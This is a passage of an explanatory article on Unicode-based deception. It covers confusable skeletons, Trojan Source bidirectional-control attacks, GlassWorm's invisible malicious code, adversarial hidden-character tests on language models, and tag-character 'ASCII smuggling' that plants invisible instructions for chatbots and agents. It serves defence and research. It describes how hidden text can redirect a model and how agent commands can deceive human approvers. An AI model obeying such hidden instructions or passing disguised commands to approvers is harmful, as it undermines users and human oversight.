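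In a follow-up, *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, paultendo withdrew his earlier claim that the 31 entries were wrong and concluded that none of these outcomes lets a spoof through. That is true of a system that rejects every name containing a character from the table. But a system that only compares a name's skeleton with those of existing usernames would accept "ſteve", as paultendo also points out. How much this matters depends on whether readers would read the first letter as an s or an f.

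For the other 30 characters, the order usually doesn't affect the final skeleton. The table maps a bold 0 directly to O, and if NFKC turns it into a plain 0 first, the table maps that to O as well. The same happens with the ones and the capital I's. The order does matter if a program converts names to lowercase between the two steps. A capital I looks like an l but a lowercase i does not, so the conversion removes the resemblance before the program checks for it. For this reason, Ergo, a chat server that uses skeletons to stop people from impersonating each other's nicknames, computes the skeleton before changing the case.

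A system that follows the rest of UTS 39 avoids the conflict. NFKC changes all 31 characters, so the recommended character set for identifiers excludes them, and the system can reject "ſteve" before it computes anything. Systems that allow a wider set of characters still have to choose an order. paultendo surveyed twelve systems and found none that fed NFKC output directly into the confusables lookup. Five used NFD. The Rust compiler used NFC, because NFKC would merge some symbols that mathematicians want to keep distinct.

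By his count, about 1,400 entries in the table map a single character to a Latin letter or digit. NFKC already converts 766 of those characters to plain text, and another 31 are the conflicts. A program still needs to look up the remaining 605, including the Cyrillic a.

paultendo asked the Consortium only to document the interaction, and called the mappings themselves correct. His report stands under a heading that, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Other Feedback for UTC #187* (2026), collects comments that don't belong anywhere else, so its presence there is not an endorsement. Version 18.0, published six months after the report, doesn't contain the note he asked for.

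### Where a language-model system has something to compare

Several parts of a language-model system do have a list of protected strings. AI agents act by calling tools, which are programs with names such as "send_email". An agent may load tools from several suppliers, and one supplier could give its tool a name that looks like the name of another supplier's tool. The software that loads the tools can compute the skeleton of each name and refuse any that matches the skeleton of a name already loaded. Few tool names need characters outside ASCII, so the software can also require level 1. Comparing skeletons is still useful for detecting collisions within ASCII, such as a 1 in place of an l.

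A coding agent that installs software packages can compare each requested name with those of well-known packages. If it finds a match, a warning seems better than a refusal, since two honest packages may share a skeleton. The comparison finds only look-alikes, so detecting a name that leaves out a letter of a well-known one would require a separate test for misspellings. User names matter wherever a model gives some people's messages more weight than others', and the system can check them at registration, as Ergo does.

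In each of these cases, the table predicts what a person would confuse, because its compilers judged how characters look on a screen. A model receives different tokens for the two names, so it may distinguish them where a person would not. It may also confuse "send_email" with "email_send", which have different skeletons and wouldn't fool a careful reader. The check mainly protects the person who approves the tool or reads the log afterwards, and protects the model only to the extent that the model makes the same mistakes as a person.

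Blocked terms are harder to handle because a filter has to find them inside longer text. The skeleton of a phrase normally appears inside the skeleton of any text that contains it, so the filter can convert both and search one for the other. However, this search also flags words that nobody disguised. Since m becomes "rn", the skeleton of "pomegranate" is "pornegranate", which a simple filter for "porn" would flag. Ergo's developers dropped the mapping from m to "rn" to reduce false positives. A filter could do the same or match only whole words, but either change would make it miss some disguises that the table covers.

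### Open prompts

An open prompt has no protected original to compare against, so the system can use only the tests that need a single string, and these work badly on ordinary writing. The search for whole-script confusables would flag common words like "scope" and "space". A test for mixed scripts within each word would flag many scientific terms, such as "β-carotene", which combines Greek and Latin.

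The false-alarm rate of these tests on prompts is hard to estimate from existing test data. paultendo's public benchmark for confusable detectors has 120 malicious cases and only 20 legitimate ones. A detector that flagged none of the 20 could still be flagging up to about 14% of legitimate names, at the 95% confidence level. The cases are also identifiers, so they don't represent paragraphs of Russian or chemistry.

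A system could still combine these tests with other evidence. One mixed-script word in a scientific question means little, but a message in which most English words contain a Cyrillic letter probably deserves a closer look. The mixed scripts would suggest that someone altered the text, without showing what the original was.

### Rewriting text with the table

A developer might be tempted to skip detection and convert every prompt to its skeleton, so that the model never receives a look-alike. The Unicode Consortium says that programs should "definitely not" use the mappings to normalize identifiers, because the output is a "hodgepodge" of scripts. On free text the damage would be worse:

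| Original | After conversion |
|---|---|
| In 2010 | ln 2OlO |
| comment | cornrnent |
| teſt | teft |
| сор (Russian for "litter") | cop |

The first two rows contain nothing unusual. If a developer converted every prompt this way, any English text with an m, a capital I, a 0 or a 1 would change, and the model would receive token sequences that rarely occur in its training data. The conversion would therefore distort harmless prompts, although it was supposed to remove this kind of distortion.

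Some Russian words would turn into different words, like the one in the table, and others would become part Latin. For example, the first four letters of город ("city") would become the Latin letters "ropo". A reader could still make out the word on screen because the shapes are similar, but the model would no longer receive the tokens it has learned for the Russian word. Removing the default-ignorable characters would also change the spelling of words in languages such as Persian that need zero-width joining characters.

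It is safer to compute the skeleton from a copy and give the model the original text. When a name matches a protected one, the program already has the genuine spelling on its list, so it can show the user both spellings and never needs to display the skeleton.

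## Source code that displays in a different order from the one it runs in

Besides identifiers such as function names, source code contains free text in comments, which are notes that the computer ignores, and in strings, which hold text for the program to print or compare. Comments and strings can be in any human language, so most programming languages accept almost any character in them, including bidirectional controls.

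Boucher and Anderson, two security researchers at the University of Cambridge, showed in *Trojan Source* that these controls can hide a flaw from the people who check a program. They disclosed the problem in November 2021 and presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2023. The attack deceives human reviewers, but the compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run, correctly processes what the file contains.

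### How a comment can pass for code

A compiler reads characters in stored order and uses punctuation, such as a closing quotation mark, to find where each comment or string ends. Software that displays plain text ignores these boundaries. If someone opens a bidirectional control inside a comment and never closes it, the control affects the rest of the line, including any code after the comment. Part of the comment can then look like code, or part of the code can look like a comment.

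Most rearrangements of a line would produce nonsense, which a reviewer would notice. Boucher and Anderson found rearrangements in which the displayed line is also valid code but has a different meaning from the code that runs.

In their C example, the reviewer sees a test that lets only administrators continue. The test is actually inside a comment, so the compiler ignores it and the program treats everyone as an administrator. In their Python example, a function appears to reduce a bank balance from 100 to 50. The word "return", which ends a function, looks like part of the description at the top but is really code, so the function stops early and the balance stays at 100. A third kind of attack makes a string longer than it looks, so the program treats two identical-looking strings as different.

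An attacker could submit such code to an open-source project, and every product that includes the project would inherit the flaw. Posting the code on a question-and-answer site could also work, because most browsers, editors and operating systems keep the controls when someone copies and pastes text. Criminals had already used the controls to disguise the file extensions of malware sent by email.

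### Languages and tools affected

Boucher and Anderson wrote test programs in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, Assembly and Solidity. Each program looked as if it would print nothing, but printed "You are an admin." All twelve were vulnerable. Only Solidity, a language for contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, already had any defense, and its compiler rejected only some kinds of bidirectional control. The attack also worked with a Chinese and an Israeli text encoding, so the problem is not specific to UTF-8.

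They then viewed the code in ten editors and on three code-hosting websites. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code displayed the deceptive version on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, and so did GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab in Chrome, Firefox and Edge. A few editors already exposed the attack. IntelliJ, for example, displayed the controls as visible characters, and Sublime Text ignored them. Many editors show comments in a different color, and the coloring sometimes looked odd near a control, but Boucher and Anderson expected most developers not to notice.

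They also defined two functions that both appeared to be called "sayHello", one with a Latin H and the other with a Cyrillic look-alike. This worked in ten of the twelve languages. An attacker could use this to replace a function that protects passwords with one that first sends the password elsewhere. GNU's compilers for C and C++ rejected the Cyrillic name, and the Rust compiler accepted it with a warning. Invisible characters in function names mostly failed because nearly all the compilers already rejected them.

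GitHub looked for uses of the reordering attack in more than a billion sets of changes to public code submitted between January and mid-October 2021. It found 7,444 with an unclosed control in a comment or string. Of these, 98.8% were false alarms, and Boucher and Anderson suspected that most came from tools that insert controls to fix text direction but don't close them. The rest included deliberately obscure JavaScript and a demonstration in a security tool. In two cases, people who had received the confidential report were trying out the technique in public. The Rust project searched its whole package registry and found no attacks.

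The search flagged fewer than one set of changes in 130,000, so a project that blocked every flagged change would rarely inconvenience anyone, even though 98.8% of the flags were false alarms. A project with many Hebrew or Arabic strings could expect more interruptions than average.

### Nineteen organizations and two CVEs

Boucher and Anderson sent their first confidential reports on July 25, 2021, giving recipients 99 days before publication. They contacted nineteen organizations that maintained compilers, editors or code-hosting sites. All nineteen confirmed receipt, and nine eventually committed to releasing a fix. Five paid rewards, averaging about $2,246. Recipients tended to close the report at once if the problem didn't resemble a familiar kind of vulnerability. Reports that named a specific product at risk got the best response.

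Security teams track flaws by their numbers in a public catalogue called CVE. The supplier of the affected product normally requests the number, but here the researchers had to ask MITRE, the issuer of last resort. MITRE issued two numbers on October 18, both against the Unicode specification. *Trojan Source*'s companion website, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, lists CVE-2021-42574 for the reordering attack and CVE-2021-42694 for look-alike function names.

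Toolmakers disagreed about who should fix the problem, as browser makers and registries had over domain names. The Rust and GCC (GNU Compiler Collection) teams changed their compilers. The LLVM project, which develops the Clang compiler, put its checks in a separate tool because it was concerned about speed. The Java team thought code editors should deal with the attack.

### Should the compiler refuse the controls?

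The simplest defense is for compilers to reject every bidirectional control. A program that has to print one can use an escape sequence, a visible code that stands for the character. But a complete ban would stop people from using the controls in Hebrew or Arabic comments that need them. Boucher and Anderson therefore preferred a narrower rule, under which the compiler rejects a control only if it is still open when the comment or string ends. A closed control can still rearrange the comment, but it can't affect the code around it.

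Boucher and Anderson wanted compilers to apply the rule by default. Opponents argued that compilers should only compile, and that such warnings belong in linters, which are separate programs that check code for questionable patterns. Boucher and Anderson replied that most C compilers already warn about one notoriously unsafe function, and that a check in the compiler protects far more people. They also recommended the same check in build systems, the software that assembles a finished product, because a company can add it without waiting for its compiler's maintainers.

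The Unicode Consortium set up a group on source code in 2021. By 2022 the group had published a first draft of a standard, and Honermann (2022) invited C++ developers to comment on it in *Seeking comments on a newly proposed Unicode TS*. The current version, *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Unicode Consortium, 2024), is Unicode Technical Standard 55 (UTS 55). It says that tools should not prohibit bidirectional controls, and it attributes the problem mainly to how editors display code.

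Under UTS 55, an editor divides each line into parts whose order matters to the programming language, such as names, operators and the contents of a string. It displays these parts in one fixed direction and applies the bidirectional rules only inside each part. Even an unclosed bidirectional control in a comment then has no effect outside the comment.

Banning control characters would not be enough, as one of the standard's examples shows. A program written in Ada appears to loop through the Hebrew alphabet from the first letter, alef, to the last, tav. The file actually specifies a range from tav to alef, which is empty, so the loop never runs. The line contains no control characters, since the Hebrew letters alone reverse the display. Even in innocent code, if a programmer translates an English error message into Hebrew, an ordinary editor may split the message in two and show other parts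 of the line in the wrong order.

Editors cannot fix the display order everywhere, because people also read code in emails and in terminals, the text windows where programmers type commands. The Consortium recommends a tool that inserts invisible left-to-right marks between the parts of a line so that it displays correctly as plain text. These marks are control characters, so a compiler that rejected every control would also reject code corrected this way.

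The narrower rule is easier to combine with UTS 55, which suggests a warning when a control's effect extends from one part of a line into another. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the check should stop compilation. For a project that accepts code from strangers, an error seems better, because it works even if a reviewer used an old editor. An error doesn't help with the Ada loop, so the project also needs correct display.

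### Look-alike names and false endings

UTS 55 also advises against highlighting every character that resembles an ASCII one. People who write in Cyrillic or Greek would get so many false alarms that they would turn the feature off, even though they are the programmers most likely to type a letter on the wrong keyboard layout by accident. The standard instead recommends comparing the bidirectional skeletons of whole names and warning when two different names in the same program have the same skeleton.

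A ban on mixed scripts would reject reasonable names such as "HTTPЗапрос", which combines an English abbreviation with the Russian word for "request". UTS 55 splits such a name where the capitals show a new word and checks each piece separately. "HTTP" and "Запрос" each use one script, so the name passes. The Russian word "Строка" with a Latin a at the end would fail, because it looks like the all-Cyrillic word.

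Comments can also mislead readers without bidirectional controls. Some characters start a new line in an editor but not for a compiler. If one of them follows a comment, the next line on screen may look like a safety check, but the compiler treats it as part of the comment. UTS 55 recommends that compilers and editors recognize the same line breaks. It also suggests a warning when a comment contains text that looks like an end-of-comment marker.

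### Defenses in use

The table combines the changes that Boucher and Anderson recorded in 2023 with those that the Unicode Consortium listed in January 2024.

| Tool | Defense |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Warning banner, with the controls shown as code points |
| Bitbucket | Controls shown as code points |
| GitLab | Controls and possible look-alikes made visible |
| Visual Studio Code | Controls and possible look-alikes made visible by default; since version 1.66, also nearly the display order of UTS 55 |
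| Visual Studio | Nearly the display order of UTS 55 |
| Emacs | Highlighting of suspicious controls |
| Rust compiler | Error for controls not written as escape sequences; warning for look-alike names |
| GCC | Warning by default for misused controls |
| Clang | No compiler warning; checks in a separate tool |
| Java | No change to the language |

Defenses are more common among code-hosting sites and editors than among compilers. None of the twelve languages had changed its specification by 2023, so a new compiler for any of them could follow the specification exactly and still accept code that uses the attack. Warnings also depend on where someone reads the code, so a programmer who downloads a project from GitHub and opens it in an old editor sees no warning.

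### Invisible code in editor extensions

In October 2025 the security company Koi Security reported a campaign it named GlassWorm, which spread through extensions for Visual Studio Code. The campaign used invisible Unicode characters to make malicious code look like blank space in code editors, whereas Trojan Source shows the reviewer a false program.

According to SecurityWeek's *Supply Chain Attack Targets VS Code Extensions With ‘GlassWorm’ Malware*, GlassWorm was meant to steal developers' passwords and access keys and drain funds from 49 cryptocurrency extensions. It also let the attackers route internet traffic through infected machines.

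Koi Security called GlassWorm the first worm, or self-spreading malware, to target these extensions. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, one of the affected registries, disputed this. Its *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) said that the malware stole credentials that could extend the attackers' reach, but did not spread on its own. It also said that the reported 35,800 downloads overstated the number of affected users, because bots had inflated the count. The attackers had used access keys that developers had exposed by mistake, so the registry cancelled those keys and removed the extensions.

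The foundation declared the incident closed as of October 21, 2025, but the campaign continued elsewhere. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes how, on May 26, 2026, the security company, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation cut all four channels the attackers used to control infected machines. Between early 2025 and the takedown, the attackers had infected hundreds of pieces of open-source software, according to CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike disrupts Glassworm botnet that preyed on open-source supply chain*. Some of the threat remained after the takedown. Boychenko (2026), in *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders*, reported on October 2 that two malicious themes for Visual Studio Code belonged to a group of extensions linked to GlassWorm, with thousands of installs.

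These totals describe a criminal campaign and don't measure how often invisible characters kept the code from being noticed. Most people also install an extension without reading its code, so hiding the code mattered mainly for the few who looked.

Warnings about bidirectional controls might not catch this method, because it doesn't reorder text. UTS 55 recommends that editors offer a way to show all normally invisible characters, with discreet symbols for those that some languages need in ordinary spelling. Scanners can detect the method more easily than people can, because a program can count invisible characters, and long runs of them have hardly any legitimate use in source code. In response to GlassWorm, the Eclipse Foundation announced automatic scans of every extension at publication.

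### When a language model reviews the code

A language model that reads a source file as text receives the characters in stored order, as a compiler does. In Boucher and Anderson's C example, the text it receives has the administrator test inside a comment, followed by code that runs for everyone, although the screen shows the test as working code. A model that works from screenshots, as some AI agents do, would receive the same misleading display as a person.

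A model that receives the source code in its true order can still review it incorrectly. It has to recognize that the test is part of the comment, even though the test looks like code and comes with some unusual tokens.

*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) tests how well GPT models understand source code altered in four ways: with a control character that reorders text, an invisible character, a backspace character that can remove text from view, and look-alike letters. A test of understanding doesn't establish whether a model would notice the reordering controls and warn users, because a model might explain the program correctly without mentioning them, or mention them and still misread the program. Good evidence on whether current models give such warnings unprompted is still lacking.

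A system doesn't have to rely on the model to detect bidirectional controls. A short program can find every one by searching the file for the few code points involved. The search can run before the model receives the code, and its results can go to both the model and the human reviewer. That leaves the model to analyze what the code does, which the search can't do.

Some systems may delete the bidirectional control characters before the model reads the file. This does little harm to the review, because the remaining characters stay in stored order, but it removes evidence that someone may have tried to deceive a reviewer. The system should therefore record what it deleted.

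A developer might not believe a correct review. Suppose the model reports that the administrator test is only a comment and never runs. The developer sees the test on the screen and concludes that the model made a mistake. If the control characters were visible, the developer could see why the model's report differs from the displayed code.

### When a person approves the model's work

Coding agents often ask a person for permission before changing a file or running a command. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on the security of such agents, applies Trojan Source to this step. Someone who approves a "sudo" command, which runs with administrator rights, may approve a different command from the one on screen. Bash, a command language, was one of the twelve languages that Boucher and Anderson found vulnerable.

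A model might pass on a misleading command without any intent to deceive, by copying it from a web page, along with any control characters in it, into the approval window. The model and the computer would both work with the stored text, but the person whose approval is supposed to make the action safe would see it in a different order. Instructions hidden in a file to influence the agent are a separate danger because they target the model.

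Commands seldom need bidirectional controls, so an approval window can refuse any command that contains one, or display the control as a visible code. For file names in Hebrew or Arabic, it can show each part of the command separately, as UTS 55 recommends for source code. The window should take its text from the command that will run, not from the model's description, which could be wrong even when every character is visible.

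Code that a model writes needs the same checks as code from a stranger. A compiler error works regardless of who wrote or approved the line. GitHub's banner appears on a web page, so an agent that downloads the files directly may never receive the warning, and the person who approves the agent's changes in a terminal may not see it either.

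## The first systematic tests on language systems

A compiler follows exact rules, so a character in a comment cannot change what a program does, but a language model learns from examples what text usually looks like, and a character without any meaning can still change its answer. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) showed that translation models failed on misspelled text that people read without trouble. *Fall of Giants* (2021), a study of commercial text services, used zero-width characters, which people can't see, unlike misspellings. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) then tested four kinds of hidden change on five language tasks. Boucher and one of these colleagues, Anderson, also wrote *Trojan Source*.

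### Four classes of change

The study covers changes that leave the displayed text identical, or so nearly identical that an average reader wouldn't notice in a common font.

| Class | Why the reader sees nothing | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | The font draws nothing for them | Extra tokens, often "unknown" ones; inside a word, they also split it into pieces |
| Homoglyphs | The font draws the same shape, or nearly the same | A rare token or an "unknown" one in place of a familiar word |
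| Reorderings | Bidirectional controls put scrambled characters into a readable order on screen | The controls, and the characters in their scrambled order |
| Deletions | A backspace removes the character before it from the display | The removed character and the backspace |

The deletion class is less practical than the other three. Most programs don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so an attacker generally has to send the characters directly to the model. The researchers' website, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, adds that deletions stay hidden only in some settings. Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), reports later tests in which deletions left visible traces in most web browsers.

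Reorderings can deceive the person instead of the model. In one of the study's examples, the screen shows "Send money to account 1234", but the file contains 4321. The model translates the stored text correctly, so the French also contains 4321, and the person who checked the English on screen has the wrong number.

### How the tests worked

Boucher and colleagues tested five open models and three commercial services. They assumed an attacker who could send text to a system and see its output, but could not look inside it. For each sentence, a search program tried a few hundred altered versions and kept the one that did the most damage. The results therefore show the effect of a deliberate attack, and a stray invisible character from a web page would usually do less harm.

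The tests allowed zero to five changes per sentence. One change meant one invisible character, one replaced letter, one swap of neighboring characters, or one extra character with its backspace. A single swap took ten control characters, so the same number of changes could add different amounts of text. This makes comparisons between the classes of attack unreliable.

| Task | System | Sentences | Result |
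|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | Facebook's Fairseq | 500 | Translations got worse with each added change |
| English to French | Google Translate, Microsoft Azure | 20 | Sentences altered to mislead one service also misled the other |
| Detecting abuse | IBM's classifier | 250 | Performance fell by up to 75% |
| Detecting abuse | Google's Perspective | 50 | The service missed more of the abusive sentences |
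| Whether one sentence follows from another | Facebook's RoBERTa | 100 | The attacker's chosen answer up to 80.0% of the time, against 33% without changes |
| Labeling names of people, places and organizations | A BERT model | 500 | The attacker's chosen label up to 90.2% of the time |
| Recognizing emotions | A DistilBERT model | 500 | The attacker's chosen emotion up to 79.2% of the time, against 17% without changes |

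The percentages in the last three rows are for five changes. The 33% and 17% are the success rates without any changes, because the model's original output already matches one of the three answers or one of the six emotions. The 90.2% is harder to interpret because the researchers counted a success if any token in the sentence received the chosen label, and some sentences presumably already contained a name of that kind.

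### What one and three changes did

The researchers concluded that one change could significantly reduce a model's performance and that three broke most models. RoBERTa's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, for example, dropped significantly after one change. The paper presents most of these results as graphs, but it gives exact scores for one sentence, "And I think about my father." The scores use BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, with 100 for a perfect match.

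| Invisible characters added | BLEU | The French translation, put back into English |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | And I think about my father. |
| 1 | 19.3 | And I think that it's the end of the road for my father. |
| 2 | 12.4 | And I think that worry about my body fat worries him. |
| 3 | 1.9 | A person's soul must not be confused with another person's soul. |
| 5 | 0.9 | The word "And" about forty times, then fragments |

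The characters caused errors by splitting words. One split "about" into "a" and "bout", which is French for "end", and another split "father" into "fat" and "her". With one or two changes the output is still fluent French, so a reader who doesn't know the original would have no reason to doubt it.

The study's introduction overstates the results when it says that untargeted attacks reduced the performance of all eight systems to near zero. IBM's classifier lost at most 75% of its performance, and invisible characters had no effect on that classifier, the name labeler or the emotion model. The commercial translation tests used only 20 short sentences, which was enough to show that the services were vulnerable but not to estimate how often an attack would work.

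Some sentences altered with hidden characters took the translation model at least twice as long to process, so an attacker could use them to overload a service. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same words with 250 invisible characters added returned none until the researchers reported the problem.

### What the defenses achieved and cost

The simplest defense against invisible characters is to delete them before the model receives the text. The researchers didn't test this separately, but they suspected that the tokenizers of the three unaffected models already ignored the characters. If so, the characters were in effect deleted, which gave those models complete protection in the tests with no measured drawback. The tests were in English, though, and some other languages need these characters for correct spelling. For systems that have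 to keep them, the researchers suggested adding them to the tokenizer's vocabulary.

Boucher later doubted that better tokenizers would be enough. Even if the vocabulary contains invisible characters, a sentence full of them is still unlike the model's training text. A tokenizer also can't restore the order of scrambled characters.

To defend against reordering, a system can warn the user about bidirectional controls, remove them from what the user sees, or rearrange the stored text to match the screen. Deleting the controls only from the model's input does little harm in source code, but in the bank example it would leave 4321, which is not what the person saw. Rearranging the text would give the model 1234, but if a system rearranged all text this way, Hebrew and Arabic words would reach the model backwards. It would be safer to rearrange only text that contains an explicit control, and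 to ask the user when the result changes a number.

Deletions are easier to handle because a backspace character has hardly any legitimate use in a prompt. The system can carry out the deletion before the model receives the text, or raise a warning.

The researchers considered homoglyphs the hardest class to defend against. They suggested replacing unusual look-alikes with common characters, but gave no measurements and called building a suitable table daunting. Converting all text with the Unicode Consortium's table would damage ordinary English and Russian. Boucher's thesis proposes a narrower rule that changes only words that mix scripts. The program finds the script that most of the word's letters belong to and converts only the others, so an all-Russian word stays intact. However, the rule would also alter "Toys-Я-Us", and like other script tests it misses words written entirely in look-alikes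 from another script and swaps within one script.

Boucher and colleagues fully measured only one defense, optical character recognition (OCR), which converts an image of text into characters. A program drew each input as an image, read it with OCR and gave the result to the translation model. They retested the altered sentences with this defense, using 500 for each class of attack. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most that used homoglyphs. But OCR also misread some ordinary text, which lowered BLEU scores on unaltered sentences by 6.2%.

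Much of this benefit came from the program applying the bidirectional controls and carrying out the deletions before it drew the image for OCR. Deleting the invisible characters would have exactly restored the sentences containing them, without the 6.2% loss. OCR was therefore only really necessary for homoglyphs, where it was least reliable.

The test was also easier than a real attack would be. The search program had chosen its changes to mislead only the translation model, and the researchers had tuned the OCR software to the one font used for the images. An attacker who knew about the defense could look for characters that the OCR software misreads.

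### Do newer models still misread such text?

The 2021 results are now mostly of historical interest because the models tested were translation systems and classifiers from around 2020, much smaller than today's language models. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) found that newer translation models and large language models handled many kinds of noise, such as spelling errors, far better than older models, even when they did no better on clean text. None of the open models had been specially trained to handle noise.

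Chatbots were still vulnerable in 2023. Boucher gave article titles to Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, and to Google's Bard, and compared the web pages they cited. Invisible characters changed between 18% and 37% of the citations, while homoglyphs and reorderings changed at least 93%. The attacks affected nearly every character in these titles, far more than in the 2021 sentences. A different citation is not always worse, so the figures show that the altered input affected the citations but don't measure how badly the chatbots misread it.

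*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* tested all four classes on 300 pieces of JavaScript. Each model received a program and a description and had to determine whether they matched. The right answer was always "Yes". All the models scored 100% on clean code. With a fifth of the eligible characters altered, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was right 60% to 87% of the time, depending on the class. GPT-4o, a newer model, was right in 51 of 6,000 cases.

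GPT-4o probably did not understand the code that much worse than its predecessor. According to the study, the model detected the strange characters and answered "No" as a precaution, perhaps because of a built-in safeguard. A simpler possibility is that "No" was the correct answer about the stored code, since a program with its characters reversed or its keywords spelled in Cyrillic often won't run. The test had no pairs that really failed to match, so it can't separate caution from misreading.

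Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of invisible characters on newer models, in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. They wanted to make it harder for students to paste exam questions into a chatbot, so they put at least one invisible character after every visible one. A 200-character question therefore received at least 200, compared with at most five per sentence in 2021. The table shows the accuracy of two models on grade-school math problems.

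| Model | Unaltered | One per character | Three per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 95.6% | 57.5% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 70.6% |

Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, but families differed widely, and Llama models could hardly handle the altered text. Adding a long, irrelevant introduction, altered in the same way, before the problem also reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 57.5% to 22.3%. This is a concern for systems that read whole documents.

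Zhuo and colleagues also separated the effect of broken-up words from the effect of the extra characters, which the 2021 study had not done. When they fed clean problems to the larger Qwen3-32B one character per token, its accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%. Broken-up words alone are thus a minor problem for a large model, and the extra characters cause most of the loss in accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest version, fell from 58.9% to 24.0% on the same test.

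Models can partly repair the text themselves. Without its extended reasoning mode, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the problems that had one invisible character per visible one. An instruction to remove the noise raised this to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%. A short program that deleted the characters beforehand would have restored the original problems and the model's 94.1% accuracy on them. The program would have to delete more than the three zero-width characters from the 2021 study, because Zhuo and colleagues used other characters, called variation selectors.

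### Look-alike characters in 2026

How well a model handles an unusual character seems to depend partly on whether the character appeared in its training data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), converting text to full-width characters barely changed average accuracy (0.610 compared with 0.609). Full-width letters are common in Japanese text, and some tokenizers convert them to ordinary ones. Wrong characters in the same questions lowered accuracy substantially. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models read many look-alikes as the intended characters but missed some that people can read easily.

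In the largest recent test, *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classify Chinese posts as abusive or acceptable. The researchers altered characters in the posts by writing their parts separately or by replacing parts with similar symbols from other scripts. The altered text looks odd to readers, so it doesn't meet the 2021 definition of a hidden change, but they can still read it. Two people who saw the altered characters without context identified 99% of them.

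Across 176,916 comparisons, the models kept 75.7% of the decisions they had made correctly on the original text. The rate of missed harmful posts rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the rate of harmless posts wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. Changing the words that made a post abusive caused more errors than changing the rest of the post.

The 75.7% figure overstates the models' fragility. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, so the changes must also have turned many wrong decisions into right ones. On a smaller, balanced set of posts, the models had agreed with the reference labels only about 65% of the time before any alteration. If that was typical, the changes turned about 16% of all decisions from right to wrong and about 11% from wrong to right. Many of the posts were probably close calls, where almost any alteration would change the decision. The human annotators often disagreed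 about them too.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving the models an image of the text, a modern counterpart to the OCR defense. The share of correct decisions that stayed correct rose from 76.2% to 80.7% for characters with parts from other scripts, but fell from 83.6% to 78.1% for characters split into Chinese parts. The image figures exclude two of the 12 models, which couldn't take images. An image removes hidden differences between the file and the screen, but this text also looked altered on screen, so the models still had to work out the intended characters. A warning in the prompt about disguised characters helped by only 1 to 1.5 points.

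### Misreading a message and obeying a hidden one

In nearly all of these tests, the person and the model are supposed to receive the same message, and the hidden change makes the model worse at understanding it. The harm is a wrong translation, a missed threat or a failed exam question. None of the tests measured whether a model would follow an instruction that the person couldn't see.

Zhuo and colleagues describe both methods as ways to prevent cheating. An examiner can add invisible noise to make a chatbot's answers worse, or an invisible instruction, such as one to give a variable in the program a particular name. If that name appears in a student's answer, the examiner knows the answer came from a chatbot. The noise works only if the model misreads the text, but the instruction requires the model to read the hidden text correctly and follow it.

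The improvement in reading distorted text from the translation systems of 2020 to DeepSeek-Reasoner therefore helps content filters recognize disguised threats, but it may also make agents more vulnerable to instructions hidden in the documents they open. A model that can recover a math problem from text that is three-quarters noise can probably also recover a command that its user never saw.

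## Hidden instructions in tag characters

Tag characters can carry a message, unlike the invisible characters in the 2021 tests, which were only noise. The block from U+E0000 to U+E007F has an invisible counterpart for each ASCII letter, digit and punctuation mark, so a string of tag characters can spell out a hidden sentence. Some language models can read the sentence and may follow any instructions in it.

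### From language labels to flags

The Unicode Consortium created the block of tag characters so that plain text could contain invisible labels identifying its language. It later deprecated the labels, meaning it advised against using them, but kept the characters in the standard.

Tag characters later gained a second use in some flag emoji. Most flag emoji consist of two special symbols for a country's two-letter code, such as U and S for the United States. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales instead consist of a black flag, several tag characters for the region's code, and a final tag character that marks the end, as Amazon Web Services explains in *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*. Software that recognizes the sequence draws the right flag, while other software draws a plain black one.

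This fallback works only if software draws nothing for tag characters it doesn't understand. The same software also draws nothing when no flag precedes them. In the discussion under Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024), one participant thought it would be safer for browsers and other programs to display the characters as gibberish. That would make a hidden message easy to notice, but it would also put clutter after the three flags in software that doesn't support them.

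### A message that only the model receives

On January 11, 2024, the security researcher Riley Goodside posted a demonstration on Twitter using a harmless-looking text that someone might paste into ChatGPT. Invisible instructions in the text made the chatbot create a picture with DALL-E, an image generator, according to *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on the security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. Robust Intelligence (2024) reported in March that another user had soon found that Grok, Twitter's own chatbot, was also affected. The technique became known as ASCII smuggling.

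Models can probably read tag characters because of how tokenizers split them. According to researcher Rich Harang, whose explanation Cisco relays, the tokenizer breaks each tag character into several tokens, some of which are always the same while the rest depend on the letter. The hidden sentence therefore reaches the model as something like a simple substitution cipher, and the model can ignore the repeated tokens. Trend Micro, a security company, adds that the model must also be capable enough to work out the original meaning. Rehberger suspected that the training data had contained such characters, which would have given models a chance to learn the cipher.

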